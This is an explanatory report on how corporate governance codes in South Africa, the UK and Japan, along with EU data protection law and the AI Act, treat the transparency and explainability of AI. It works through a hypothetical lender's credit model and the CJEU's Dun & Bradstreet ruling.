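# Transparency and explainability of AI in corporate governance codes: what companies can explain in practice

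## What do transparency, explainability and interpretability mean for a company that uses AI?

A corporate governance code sets out principles and practices for boards, the bodies that direct companies and answer for them. Codes cover who should sit on the board, how it should oversee risk and what it should tell shareholders. Those who write the codes, along with financial supervisors and legislators, now also expect boards to make sure that any artificial intelligence (AI) a company uses is transparent and explainable, but they usually don't say what would count as an explanation. Companies have to work out for themselves what explanations they can give. Their first difficulty is that transparency, explainability and interpretability are different things, and the official bodies that define them disagree about which term means what.

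### How governance codes work

The OECD (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compared 52 jurisdictions in its *Corporate Governance Factbook 2025* and found that almost all of them have a national corporate governance code or an equivalent. In 83% of the jurisdictions the code is not binding, and a company either follows it or publishes its reasons for not doing so. A further 12% mix voluntary and binding provisions. Only three countries rely on binding rules alone. India and the United States use laws and listing rules, while China has a mandatory code. A regulator, a stock exchange or a private association may maintain the code. In 73% of the jurisdictions, an institution publishes a national report on how far listed companies follow it.

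The usual disclosure rule is "comply or explain". In the United Kingdom, the regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), writes the corporate governance code, which contains broad principles and more specific provisions. According to the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), the listing rules require commercial companies and closed-ended investment funds to apply the principles and either comply with each provision or explain why they have not. For example, one provision recommends that a chair serve no more than nine years, but a company may keep its chair for a tenth if it gives the reasons in its annual report. Investors then decide whether the reasons are good enough, and press the directors if they are not.

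South Africa uses "apply and explain". Under the Institute of Directors in South Africa's *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa 2025* (2025), an organisation applies every principle, explains each recommended practice that it has modified or not adopted, and closes with the opinion of its governing body (the South African term for the board) on whether this achieved the intended outcomes. The UK and South African regimes are closer than their names suggest, since a UK listed company must also apply the principles. King V differs mainly in covering organisations of every type and size and in including the governing body's opinion on outcomes.

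In both names, "explain" refers to the company's conduct. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) contains a checklist for a good explanation: the background to the departure, a convincing rationale, the risks and what the company is doing about them, whether and when it intends to comply, and plain language throughout. Directors can meet that standard because they made the choice and know their reasons. Even so, the FRC found that several companies had reported full compliance without disclosing that they had departed from a provision. It is harder to explain what an AI system produced, because nobody at the company chose the output and so nobody can simply recall the reasons for it.

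### Why nobody can read a large model like a rulebook

Suppose a lender declines an online loan application. If the lender worked from a rulebook, an employee could find the rule behind the decision, such as one against lending to people who have recently missed a payment, and ask whoever wrote it what it was for.

This lender instead uses a trained model, a formula that turns facts about the applicant, such as income, existing debt and time in the current job, into a score. Each of these inputs is called a feature. The formula also contains adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which no one at the lender sets by hand. Training software repeatedly runs the formula on past loans whose outcomes the lender knows, measures how wrong the predictions were, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors.

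Some trained models remain easy to read. A very simple one might have the form

*score = a + b × income − c × existing debt*

where training has settled the values of *a*, *b* and *c*. An employee can see how many points the applicant's debt cost, and can see that each unit of debt costs every applicant the same. A short decision tree, which is a sequence of if-then questions, is just as legible. Specialists call such models inherently interpretable.

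A neural network, the design behind most recent AI, by contrast passes the features through layers of small calculating units. Each unit adds up weighted values from the layer before and applies a curve or a cut-off to the total. After a few layers, the effect of a little more income depends on the applicant's debt, job history and every other feature, so no single number is the weight of income. Many networks also have more parameters than training examples, so many different settings of the weights would have fitted the same past loans about equally well. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) at the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) conclude that nobody can attribute the output of a deep network with certainty to particular combinations of its inputs.

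Suppose the lender also uses a large language model (LLM) to summarise bank statements or draft the letter of refusal. An LLM is a neural network trained on text that produces its output one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next words or fragments, and the software picks one at random from the more likely candidates. The same request can therefore produce different text on different occasions. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Reading them would not explain the model's output, because a single parameter does not correspond to anything a person could state as a rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, says that the inner workings of general-purpose models "remain poorly understood" and lists this among the obstacles to managing risk.

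A company that buys an LLM may also know little about its training data and methods, because developers often keep these secret. A board can address this secrecy with a better contract that obliges the supplier to disclose what it knows, but a contract cannot help when the model is so complex that the supplier does not understand it either.

### Three words and their rival definitions

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish the terms by the question each one answers. Explainability is the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, and it answers why the model produced that output. Interpretability is the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, and it answers how the model arrived at the output. An inherently interpretable model is also explainable, but an explainable model need not be interpretable. The lender's simple formula is both. If the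 lender replaces it with a neural network, people can no longer understand the inner workings, but a separate method can still indicate that existing debt counted heavily against this applicant. Both properties come in degrees, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to settle for "yes, to a certain extent". How much explainability is enough depends on the use and on who is asking.

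The FSI paper does not formally define transparency. It treats transparency as a precondition for any supervisor's assessment, and as partly dependent on whether a firm built the model in-house or bought it from a supplier that keeps the code secret. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, a commentary on the organisation's AI principles, gives a fuller account. Transparency there starts with disclosing that AI is in use, and also covers how its makers developed and trained the system, how it operates and where they deploy it. It does not generally extend to source code or proprietary data sets. Transparency in this sense is openness about the system and its limits. A company can be entirely open in this way even if nobody can interpret its model, and it may also keep an easily readable scorecard secret.

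Other bodies define these terms differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a framework for managing AI risk, which it is now revising. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of that framework, transparency covers "what happened", explainability covers "how" a system made a decision, and interpretability covers "why" it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. The FSI paper uses explainability and interpretability the other way round, as it acknowledges in a footnote.

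The swap affects what a company publishes. Suppose the lender runs a neural network and has a tool that reports which features counted most for any applicant. By NIST's definition, the tool makes the model more interpretable. Under the FSI paper's definitions, the model is partly explainable but still uninterpretable. If the lender's annual report said "our credit model is interpretable", the claim would be defensible under NIST's definition but false under the FSI paper's.

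Bank regulators have their own definitions of explainability, several of which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collect in their FSI paper. US agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority defines it as the degree to which people can understand the workings of a model in non-technical terms. Both definitions are closer to what the paper calls interpretability, so a bank could meet the paper's definition of explainability by explaining one decision after the fact and still not meet its own regulator's definition.

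The OECD also changes who the explanation is for. It defines explainability as enabling the people affected by an outcome to understand how the system arrived at it, and links this to their ability to challenge the outcome. A chart that satisfies the lender's own statisticians would not be enough if the applicant could not understand it. The OECD is less demanding in another respect. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers revised in 2024, calls for plain information about the factors and logic behind a decision only "where feasible and useful". In the commentary, the OECD acknowledges that requiring explainability may reduce accuracy if it forces developers to cut the variables down to a number that people can follow.

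Specialists are not much more consistent in how they use these terms. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with people in industry and academia about their usage. In 10 of 15 interviews, participants associated interpretability with the model and its internals, regardless of the particular output, as the FSI paper does. The sample is small, and in the literature the researchers reviewed, some authors treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms, while others distinguish them but disagree on how. Still, the FSI paper's usage is practical for a company because it separates an account of a decision from an understanding of how the model works, and a company may have one without the other.

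### What the lender can show, and to whom

When the applicant complains about the refusal, the lender can draw on three kinds of evidence. Documentation is what people wrote about the system's purpose, data, design, test results, known limits and approvals. A post-hoc explanation is an account of the output made afterwards by a separate method that probes or approximates the model, for instance by changing the applicant's debt slightly and seeing what happens to the score. An auditable log is a record the system makes automatically as it runs. It might include the input values, the model version, the score, the time and any intervention by an employee, in a form that lets a third party check whether anyone has altered it.

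In *What goes into an explanation?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), divides explanations more coarsely, into two types. Process-based explanations cover how a system is governed across its design and deployment, while outcome-based explanations cover what happened in a particular decision. Documentation belongs to the first type. The second type needs to be divided further, because a post-hoc explanation is an estimate of why the model gave a particular score, while a log records what happened, and they go wrong in different ways.

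Suppose a broken data feed delivered the applicant's income as zero. The documentation may still be accurate, since the model is working as its designers described. The post-hoc explanation may also be correct that low income counted most against the application. Yet the applicant, who earns a good salary, receives a letter that describes the model's reasoning accurately but is wrong about their income. Someone can discover the error only by comparing the log with the application form and seeing that the system scored a zero the applicant never entered. The log cannot show why the model gives income so much influence, or whether anyone tested that before launch.

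A director mostly needs documentation. Financial supervisors expect firms to control how they build, check and use models, which is known as model risk management. Under many of the guidelines that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed, the board and senior management should understand the firm's models well enough to challenge them, and a board can't gain that understanding by looking at one applicant at a time. The applicant, by contrast, wants a *local* explanation, which concerns a single output, and has little use for a *global* one, which describes how the model behaves across all applicants. Developers, validators and supervisors care more about global explanations.

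An auditor needs the log to test whether the system that ran was the one documented, and whether employees followed the controls the board approved. Logs matter even more if the lender uses an agent for part of the work. An agent is a system, usually built on an LLM, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The auditor then has to reconstruct all of those actions, and an explanation of the final output would cover only the last one.

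Supervisors may ask for all three kinds of evidence, and how deeply they question a firm depends on what is at stake. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Swiss supervisor FINMA, which examined explainability more closely where a firm had to justify decisions to investors, clients, employees, its audit firm or FINMA itself. FINMA assessed what drives an application's results and how the application behaves under different conditions, so that its staff could judge whether the results were plausible and robust.

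The lender may not hold all of this evidence. If it bought its model, the provider (the company that built the system) has the training records and may be the only one with access to the weights. But the lender, as the deployer (the company that uses the system), receives the applicant's complaint. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because the models came from third parties.

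## What do corporate governance codes ask of boards, and what do companies report?

The word "explainability" appears in South Africa's corporate governance code but not in Japan's, and the UK covers AI in guidance that boards don't have to follow. A board can't learn from any of the three whether its credit model is explainable enough. It also can't yet follow other companies' examples, because most of the first reports under the newest rules will come out in 2027.

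### Explainability in King V

The Institute of Directors in South Africa published King V on 31 October 2025. According to Clyde & Co's *King V Code enhances principles regarding AI Governance and Cyber Risks* (2025), it replaces King IV and takes effect for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, though organisations may adopt it sooner. The law firm Michalsons notes that applying the code is voluntary.

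AI comes under Principle 10, on data, information and technology. Recommended practice 109 covers emerging technologies that an organisation acquires, develops, uses or distributes, so it applies to a lender that buys its credit model as well as one that builds its own. Paragraph (c), on AI, has two parts. The first recommends that the governing body oversee the organisation's AI's adherence to nine values: ethics, human centricity, accountability, transparency, explainability, security, privacy, fairness and trustworthiness. The second calls for clear accountability for decisions, actions, outputs and outcomes. This includes human oversight of the data, models and algorithms behind automated systems, with a means of overriding them, in proportion to the risk to the organisation and its stakeholders.

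A lender can show that it has met the second part by naming the employee who may reverse a refusal, producing the procedure for when that employee should step in, and counting the reversals in its log. Explainability is much harder to show. It is one word in a list, and the practice does not define it, specify who should receive an explanation or indicate how much explanation is enough. The Code refers readers to a separate King V Glossary for the meaning of its terms.

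Elsewhere in the Code, the Institute of Directors in South Africa does define accountability and transparency as characteristics that members of a governing body should have. Accountability means accepting "the obligation to explain or answer for the consequences" of their responsibilities, even those they have delegated. Transparency means disclosure that accounts for how they govern the organisation and how it creates or erodes value. Both definitions concern the conduct of people. A director can answer for the consequences of a credit model, for instance by reporting how many good applicants it turned away and what the lender did for them, without being able to explain any individual rejection. Explainability presumably adds something to this, since the Code lists it separately, but practice 109 doesn't specify what, so the lender has to decide.

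Some related practices are more concrete. Where an organisation relies on outsourced technology, the governing body should ensure that there are minimum requirements for the assurance suppliers give about their controls over significant risks. It should also consider having auditors or other specialists periodically check whether the organisation's use of technology is effective, compliant and ethical. A lender could rely on the first practice when negotiating with the company that built its model, and ask for test results it cannot produce itself.

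### What South African organisations have to disclose

An organisation that claims to apply King V has to publish a completed copy of the Institute of Directors in South Africa's *King V Disclosure Framework 2025* (2025) on its website. The governing body approves the contents and reviews them at least once a year. For each principle, the form opens with an "exception declaration", in which the organisation states that it has implemented every recommended practice except those it lists. For each exception, it explains why and what it has done instead to achieve the principle's objective.

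The specific disclosures that follow include four on technology, and in each the governing body states whether it is "satisfied". The first is about whether the organisation acquires, develops, uses and distributes technology effectively, lawfully and ethically. The next two cover its defences against cyber-attacks and its handling of the ethical, legal and operational risks of emerging technologies. The last is about AI and closely follows the second part of practice 109(c). It covers whether accountability is clearly established, with human oversight and override to match the risk.

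None of the four mentions explainability, so an organisation addresses the subject only by implication, when it leaves practice 109 off its list of exceptions. Suppose two lenders use the same neural network and the same tool for ranking the features behind a loan refusal. The first decides that the tool makes the model explainable and declares no exceptions. The second knows that the tool only estimates the reasons, so it lists practice 109 as an exception and describes the staff reviews it has added to compensate. Anyone comparing the two forms would probably think the second lender was worse governed, although it was only more candid about the tool's limits.

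The form's instructions offer some protection against empty answers. The governing body must provide all material information that stakeholders need for an informed assessment, and any links must lead to details specific to the practice. A conscientious lender could use the AI item to describe what its tool does. But another lender can just state that its governing body is satisfied, and a reader cannot tell whether the directors examined the model or relied on the assurance of the manager responsible for it.

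It is too soon to know which kind of answer companies will usually give. South African companies have begun applying King V to their 2026 financial years. Parmi Natesan, chief executive of the institute that publishes the code, says in JSE Magazine's *Critical point* that it is "still too early to draw conclusions about its impact". Companies whose financial year is the calendar year will finish their first year under King V on 31 December 2026.

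*Why AI is a boardroom liability under the new King V framework* (Molebale, 2026) describes oversight of AI as now a direct fiduciary duty, meaning one that directors owe to the company itself. This is a law firm's reading, and it is hard to reconcile with a voluntary code. A more cautious claim is that a court might consider King V when deciding what a careful director should have done. The court would still have to work out for itself what explainability requires.

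### The UK and Japanese codes

Japan's regulators finished revising their code in July 2026, and the UK's most recent code dates from January 2024. Unlike King V, neither code lists values for AI.

| Text | Does it name AI? | Does it call for AI to be explainable? | How does a company disclose a departure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| King V, practice 109(c) | Yes | Yes, as one of nine values, without a definition | It lists the practice as an exception, with reasons and what it did instead |
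| UK Code 2024, Provision 29 | No, but the optional guidance does | No | It identifies the provision in its annual report and explains |
| Japan's code, 2026 revision | No | No | It explains in a governance report filed with the stock exchange |

In the UK, the relevant text is Provision 29, on internal controls. A control is anything a company does to limit a risk, such as requiring a second signature on large payments. The FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster*, a short Q&A for companies, lists three things a board should include in its annual report: a description of how it monitored and reviewed the company's system of risk management and controls, a declaration that the material controls were effective on the balance sheet date, and a description of any that were not. The provision applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, so the declarations start in 2027.

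Each board decides which of its controls are material. AI appears in the guidance, which is not mandatory. CMS's *Revised UK Corporate Governance Code and Guidance* summarises the guidance's examples, which include controls over information and technology risks such as cyber security, data protection and AI. Our lender's board might decide that the yearly retesting of the credit model and the rule that an employee reviews borderline refusals are both material controls, or that neither is.

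The FRC has explained why the Code does not specifically refer to cyber risk: which risks matter is a question for the directors, and the answer depends on what the company does. The same reasoning would apply to AI. In the FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024), the questions that boards may want to discuss include whether they know of emerging technologies in use at the company, with "Responsible Artificial Intelligence" as the example, and whether their suppliers use any. Those questions are about awareness. A board could answer yes to both with no idea how any of the systems reached an output. (The FRC deals with explainability more directly in separate guidance for auditors who use AI in their own work.)

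A shareholder reading the declaration will learn little about any particular control. The FRC does not expect companies to list their material controls or say how they tested them. It believes most companies have identified 30 to 50, and that some, particularly in the financial sector, have identified more. It will not supply wording for the declaration or comment on whether a company has chosen the right controls. It expects the whole account to fit on two pages in most cases. The board decides whether anyone outside the company checks the controls.

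The FRC does not expect companies to report a control failure that they have fixed by the balance sheet date. Suppose the lender's feature-ranking tool had a fault from February to October, so that thousands of refused applicants received the wrong reasons, and the lender repaired it before its year-end in December. The board could declare the control effective and leave out the failure. The FRC does, however, expect companies to report on problems that became public during the year.

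Provision 29 is also limited as evidence of explainability, because many good controls don't depend on explaining the model's decisions. A cap on the size of any loan that the model may approve alone limits the damage from a bad decision whether or not anyone understands it. The board could truthfully declare this control effective even if nobody in the company understood the model. Such controls are a sensible way to manage risk, and may be the only way for some models, but a shareholder shouldn't take the declaration to mean that the company can explain its AI.

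Japan's code doesn't mention AI. The closest text in the Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Japan’s Corporate Governance Code* (2026) is Principle 4.4, a single sentence under which the board should establish appropriate systems of internal control and enterprise risk management. The notes to that principle mention cybersecurity, supply chain disruption and leaks of technological information, but they belong to a new category called Interpretive Guidance, which is not subject to "comply or explain". A lender listed in Tokyo could therefore comply fully with Principle 4.4 without mentioning its credit model. If it did write about the model, the board should make sure, under a more general principle, that non-financial information is accurate, clear and useful.

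The omission fits the purpose of the revision, which was to shorten the code. The Financial Services Agency's *Finalization of the Corporate Governance Code (2026 Revision)* (2026) records comments from 147 individuals and organisations on the draft. Some asked for more detail. *Japan's Corporate Governance Code* (2026), a guide for foreign readers by Miyake & Partners, reports that commenters asked the regulators to define enterprise risk management or point to an established framework for it, but the regulators declined to prescribe one.

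The Japanese regulators, though, want better explanations than comply or explain requires. *The Revised Corporate Governance Code to Promote Growth Investments* (2026), by the Financial Services Agency and Tokyo Stock Exchange, describes it as desirable for companies to tailor explanations to their own situation whether or not they comply with a principle. The code itself encourages a company that complies to describe the specific measures it has taken and why it believes they amount to compliance. Companies have until July 2027 to file their first reports under the revised code. Miyake & Partners warn them against the "hollow comply", where a company declares compliance without any structure or board discussion to support it.

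The G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance, the international model for such codes, are no more specific, and none of them calls on a board to explain an AI system's output. The principles, which the OECD revised in 2023, guide governments in writing national rules. The principle on digital technologies is for supervisors and regulators, who may use technology to enforce governance rules but should manage the risks of doing so.

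### Guidance from directors' bodies and investors

Organisations that advise directors and shareholders have been more willing to mention AI explicitly than the bodies that write governance codes. Their guidance is not binding, but a board may feel pressure to follow it when its large shareholders do.

Glass Lewis advises institutional investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings. Its *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* for Japan, for example, include a separate section on board oversight of AI. Directors of a Tokyo-listed company may therefore face questions about AI from investors even though the code they report against never mentions it.

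In the UK, the Institute of Directors' *AI Governance in the Boardroom* offers practical guidance to directors whose organisations use AI or plan to. It describes itself as a resource for oversight rather than a comprehensive document. A footnote calls AI a contested and vague term, a "catch-all", so a board has to decide what counts as AI before it can discuss explainability. The lender, for example, has to decide whether to count its old additive scorecard or only the neural network that replaced it. It can say that some of its AI is fully explainable only if it counts the scorecard.

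### What UK companies have reported so far

Reporting under the previous version of the Code is the best indication of what companies will report under Provision 29. The FRC examined a sample of 100 companies in 2023 and published the results in its *Overview of the Corporate Governance Code 2024*. It found that 84 companies reported that they had reviewed the effectiveness of their controls, and 69 reported on whether the controls were effective. Only 57 went beyond financial controls, and 27 covered all their material controls. Controls over a credit model or a chatbot are mostly operational, so many companies in the sample would have told shareholders nothing about them. The new provision explicitly covers operational, reporting and compliance controls, so it should raise these figures, but it won't necessarily make the reports more informative about AI.

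More is known about how companies use AI to write their reports. The FRC commissioned Lancaster University to study this and summarised the findings in *The use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Corporate Reporting*. The researchers interviewed 39 people, mostly senior members of reporting and investor relations teams, and collected 103 survey responses between February and April 2026. They found that 39% of the organisations were already using generative AI (here, tools built on large language models, such as Copilot and ChatGPT) for corporate reporting, and another 31% were piloting it.

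The companies in the FRC's *AI in corporate reporting* (2026) use AI and also write the reports in which they are supposed to account for it. In the survey, 36% of respondents said a lack of explainability or auditability was very much a barrier to their use of generative AI, and another 40% called it a moderate barrier. Other concerns ranked higher, with half of respondents choosing "very much" for data security, 48% for output quality (including invented facts), and 45% for underdeveloped governance and unclear accountability.

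The 70 respondents whose organisations were using or piloting these tools also described the safeguards around them:

- 61% had documentation requirements.
- 47% required a human to review the output, according to the charts. The FRC's written summary puts this at 44%.
- 40% had clear accountability for work that AI had assisted.
- 17% gave auditors controlled access to the tools, logs or outputs, and 37% planned to.

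Most of these organisations expect their staff to keep some written record of the AI they use, but few have let an auditor see what the AI did. Human review is also less common than one would expect, given that people in the study often called it essential.

The researchers also found that senior staff were much less likely than junior staff to report that generative AI was used to draft narrative text. The FRC suggests that senior teams may see less of the first drafts, and that a gap may be opening between what happens in an organisation and what its board knows. If so, some boards could in good faith sign an inaccurate statement about their company's use of AI. They would have failed at transparency, in the plain sense of disclosing that AI is in use, which is easier than explaining it.

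These results may not represent UK companies in general, because the sample is small, 44 of the respondents came from the financial sector, and the researchers recruited through several channels, including a commercial panel and emails to large listed companies. The study also covers only the use of AI in preparing reports, so it doesn't show how many companies disclose the AI they use on customers or employees.

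A larger survey also suggests that boards' understanding of AI is limited. The Chartered Governance Institute UK and Ireland questioned more than 600 governance professionals, who organise a board's work and often write its disclosures. CIR Magazine's *Governance professionals flag AI risks in corporate reporting* reports that 74% were concerned about AI's effect on the accuracy of reporting, and 37% named the board's understanding of AI as the biggest challenge. Only a minority of boards had a defined AI strategy.

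### Enforcement against overstated claims

A company that departs from a code faces little formal penalty. Miyake & Partners note that Japan imposes no fine, so companies risk only damage to their reputation and a negative reaction from shareholders. Where authorities have punished false statements about AI, they have used securities law, which prohibits misleading investors on any subject.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought the first well-known cases over companies' claims about AI in March 2024, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had told clients and the public that it used machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments, but the SEC found that it had no such capability. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The two firms settled and paid a combined $400,000 in penalties. In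 January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said that the system eliminated the need for staff to take orders, but the great majority of orders needed human help.

In all three cases the SEC could compare what a company claimed its system did with what the system actually did. It didn't need to define intelligence or explanation to see that people were completing Presto's orders. A statement such as "our AI is explainable" would be harder to prosecute, because there are so many official definitions that the company could usually find one its model met. A narrower claim would carry more legal risk. If a lender wrote that it gives every refused applicant the main reasons for the refusal, an investigator could compare a sample of its letters with the model. In some countries the applicant would have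 a legal right to those reasons regardless of what the lender wrote in its annual report.

This gives companies a reason to stay vague, because a more precise description of what they can explain is easier to disprove.

### Should a code define explainability?

Code writers have good reasons to leave the word undefined. One is that codes cover very different organisations. King V is meant for small charities as well as banks, and it advises organisations to adapt its practices to their size, complexity, ownership and impact. A definition strict enough for a bank's credit model would be far too strict for a charity that uses a chatbot to edit its newsletter.

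Technology also changes faster than codes do. Japan's code took effect in 2015, and its regulators have revised it three times since. A definition written for credit scorecards in 2015 would probably have required a company to list the inputs and their weights, which makes no sense for a language model with billions of parameters. Adding detail can also be hard even when a regulator wants to. According to CMS, the UK's FRC dropped more than half of the changes it had proposed to the Code in 2023, after feedback from companies and others, at a time when the government wanted to cut red tape.

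A code's drafters would also have to choose one of the competing definitions, and whichever they chose, some companies would answer to a supervisor that uses another. A detailed requirement encourages companies to copy standard paragraphs, a practice that regulators in London and Tokyo have spent years trying to discourage.

The case against open wording is that it produces claims nobody can test. When the lender leaves practice 109 off its list of exceptions, shareholders can't tell what it is claiming, so they can't check the claim or compare it with a competitor's. Comply or explain depends on that kind of scrutiny. Candour may also hurt a company. CMS reports complaints from market participants that the UK system works as "comply or else", with companies suffering for any departure from the Code. A board that expects this will be slow to disclose that it can only partly explain its model.

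The objection is strong, but it applies more to disclosure requirements than to the wording of the principle. A code can leave explainability undefined and still require each company to state how it interpreted the term, which systems it considered and what evidence the board saw. Japanese regulators already encourage similar disclosure, though not about AI, by asking companies that comply with a principle to describe their measures and give their grounds. In South Africa, where the code names explainability, adding one line to the disclosure form would be enough. The lender would then have to state that its tool estimates which features counted most, and a shareholder could ask how good the estimates are.

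## When does the law entitle someone to an explanation?

Corporate governance codes leave the meaning of "explain" open, but several laws on decisions about individuals give it a meaning that a court or regulator can check against the facts. These laws are especially well developed in lending. In the United States and India, lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the refusal. In the EU, data protection law requires lenders to explain the procedure that the automated system applied, and the AI Act requires them to explain the role that the AI played in the decision.

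### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human step in.

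Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a company to tell people that it makes automated decisions about them and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15(1)(h) lets people request the same information later, including after the company has turned them down. Lawyers disputed for years whether this gave people a right to have a particular decision explained. The preamble mentions such a right but is not binding, and Article 22 does not list explanation among its safeguards.

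A credit agency may owe an explanation under these rules even if it only supplies a score and leaves the decision to its customer. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in December 2023 in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

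### The Dun & Bradstreet case

A dispute over a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month settled what such an explanation must contain. An Austrian operator refused to enter into or extend the contract with a customer, called CK in the case, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from adding to what it had already told her.

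D&B had told CK little. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it had sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information also appeared to be wrong, because it showed that she had very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

An Austrian federal court ruled against D&B in October 2019. The ruling became final, but D&B supplied nothing more, and when CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city replied that D&B had already done enough. CK took the city to Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to decide what D&B should hand over. The court appointed an expert, who said D&B should disclose CK's personal data, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which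 different inputs earned the same value. The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the information. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

In February 2025 the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. The explanation must also be concise and easy to follow. The company has to provide it even if the system is complex.

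The court based this answer on the purpose of the explanation, which is to let people contest the decision. They can't do that effectively without understanding the reasons for it, and a formula doesn't help them understand. The CJEU therefore held that a company does not meet its duty merely by communicating a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail. If our lender sent a refused applicant all the weights of its neural network, the disclosure would be complete and accurate, but the applicant still wouldn't know what to dispute.

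The CJEU suggested that the Viennese court could accept a simpler explanation, in which D&B tells CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Specialists call this a counterfactual explanation. The lender might tell the applicant that the system would have approved the loan if their existing debt had been €3,000 lower. It can find that figure by rerunning the model with different inputs, without looking at the weights.

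The opening words of Article 15(1) give people a right to see their data, which is separate from the right to an explanation. The applicant whose salary was passed to the lender's model as zero would see the error in a copy of the data, but might miss it if the explanation gave only low income as the reason. Someone who suspects a mistake therefore has reason to ask for both.

### Trade secrets and the problem of proof

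Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where this would compromise a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

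So a company can still keep its formula from applicants, but it can't decide for itself that secrecy outweighs their rights, and it may have to show the formula to an authority or court. A company that buys its model and has promised the supplier complete confidentiality should make sure that the contract allows this disclosure and that the supplier will provide the information when an authority or court asks.

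The judgment gives less guidance on how to tell whether an explanation is true. The words "actually applied" require the explanation to match what determined the output, which specialists call faithfulness. D&B's statement about equal weighting was short and easy to understand, but it apparently did not describe the assessment that lost CK her contract. The CJEU held that D&B would have to explain any difference between the two results. The Viennese court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation herself, but the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list or set a test of accuracy. An applicant who doubts an explanation will probably need an authority or a court to investigate.

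### The AI Act and its postponed dates

The GDPR right is limited mainly to decisions that software makes alone. If an employee at the lender seriously considers each application, with the model's score as one factor among several, the lender can argue that Article 22 does not apply. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also covers some of these decisions. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists some of these by use, including credit scoring and recruitment. Others are high-risk because they form part of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

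*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes what providers and deployers must each explain. Apart from technical documentation, the provider must give the deployer instructions for use under Article 13, covering the system's intended purpose, its capabilities and limits, and how to interpret its output. Under Article 86, the deployer must give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The lender's explanation would therefore depend partly on what the provider had told it.

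Article 86 covers only decisions based on Annex III systems that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for deployers from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, notes that the right doesn't cover safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and electricity supply, but does cover decisions where a human is involved. Other laws may restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions, Article 86 will probably matter most where an employee makes the final decision with a model's help.

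In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. COBALT, a law firm, lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses with the 2027 date.

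It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The Omnibus did not change its date, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Formally, then, people already have the right. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A loan applicant could argue that a credit-scoring system already qualifies because Annex III names credit scoring. The lender could reply that it has no high-risk system to explain until the classification rules apply. The lender's reading seems stronger, though a cautious company would start preparing its explanations now.

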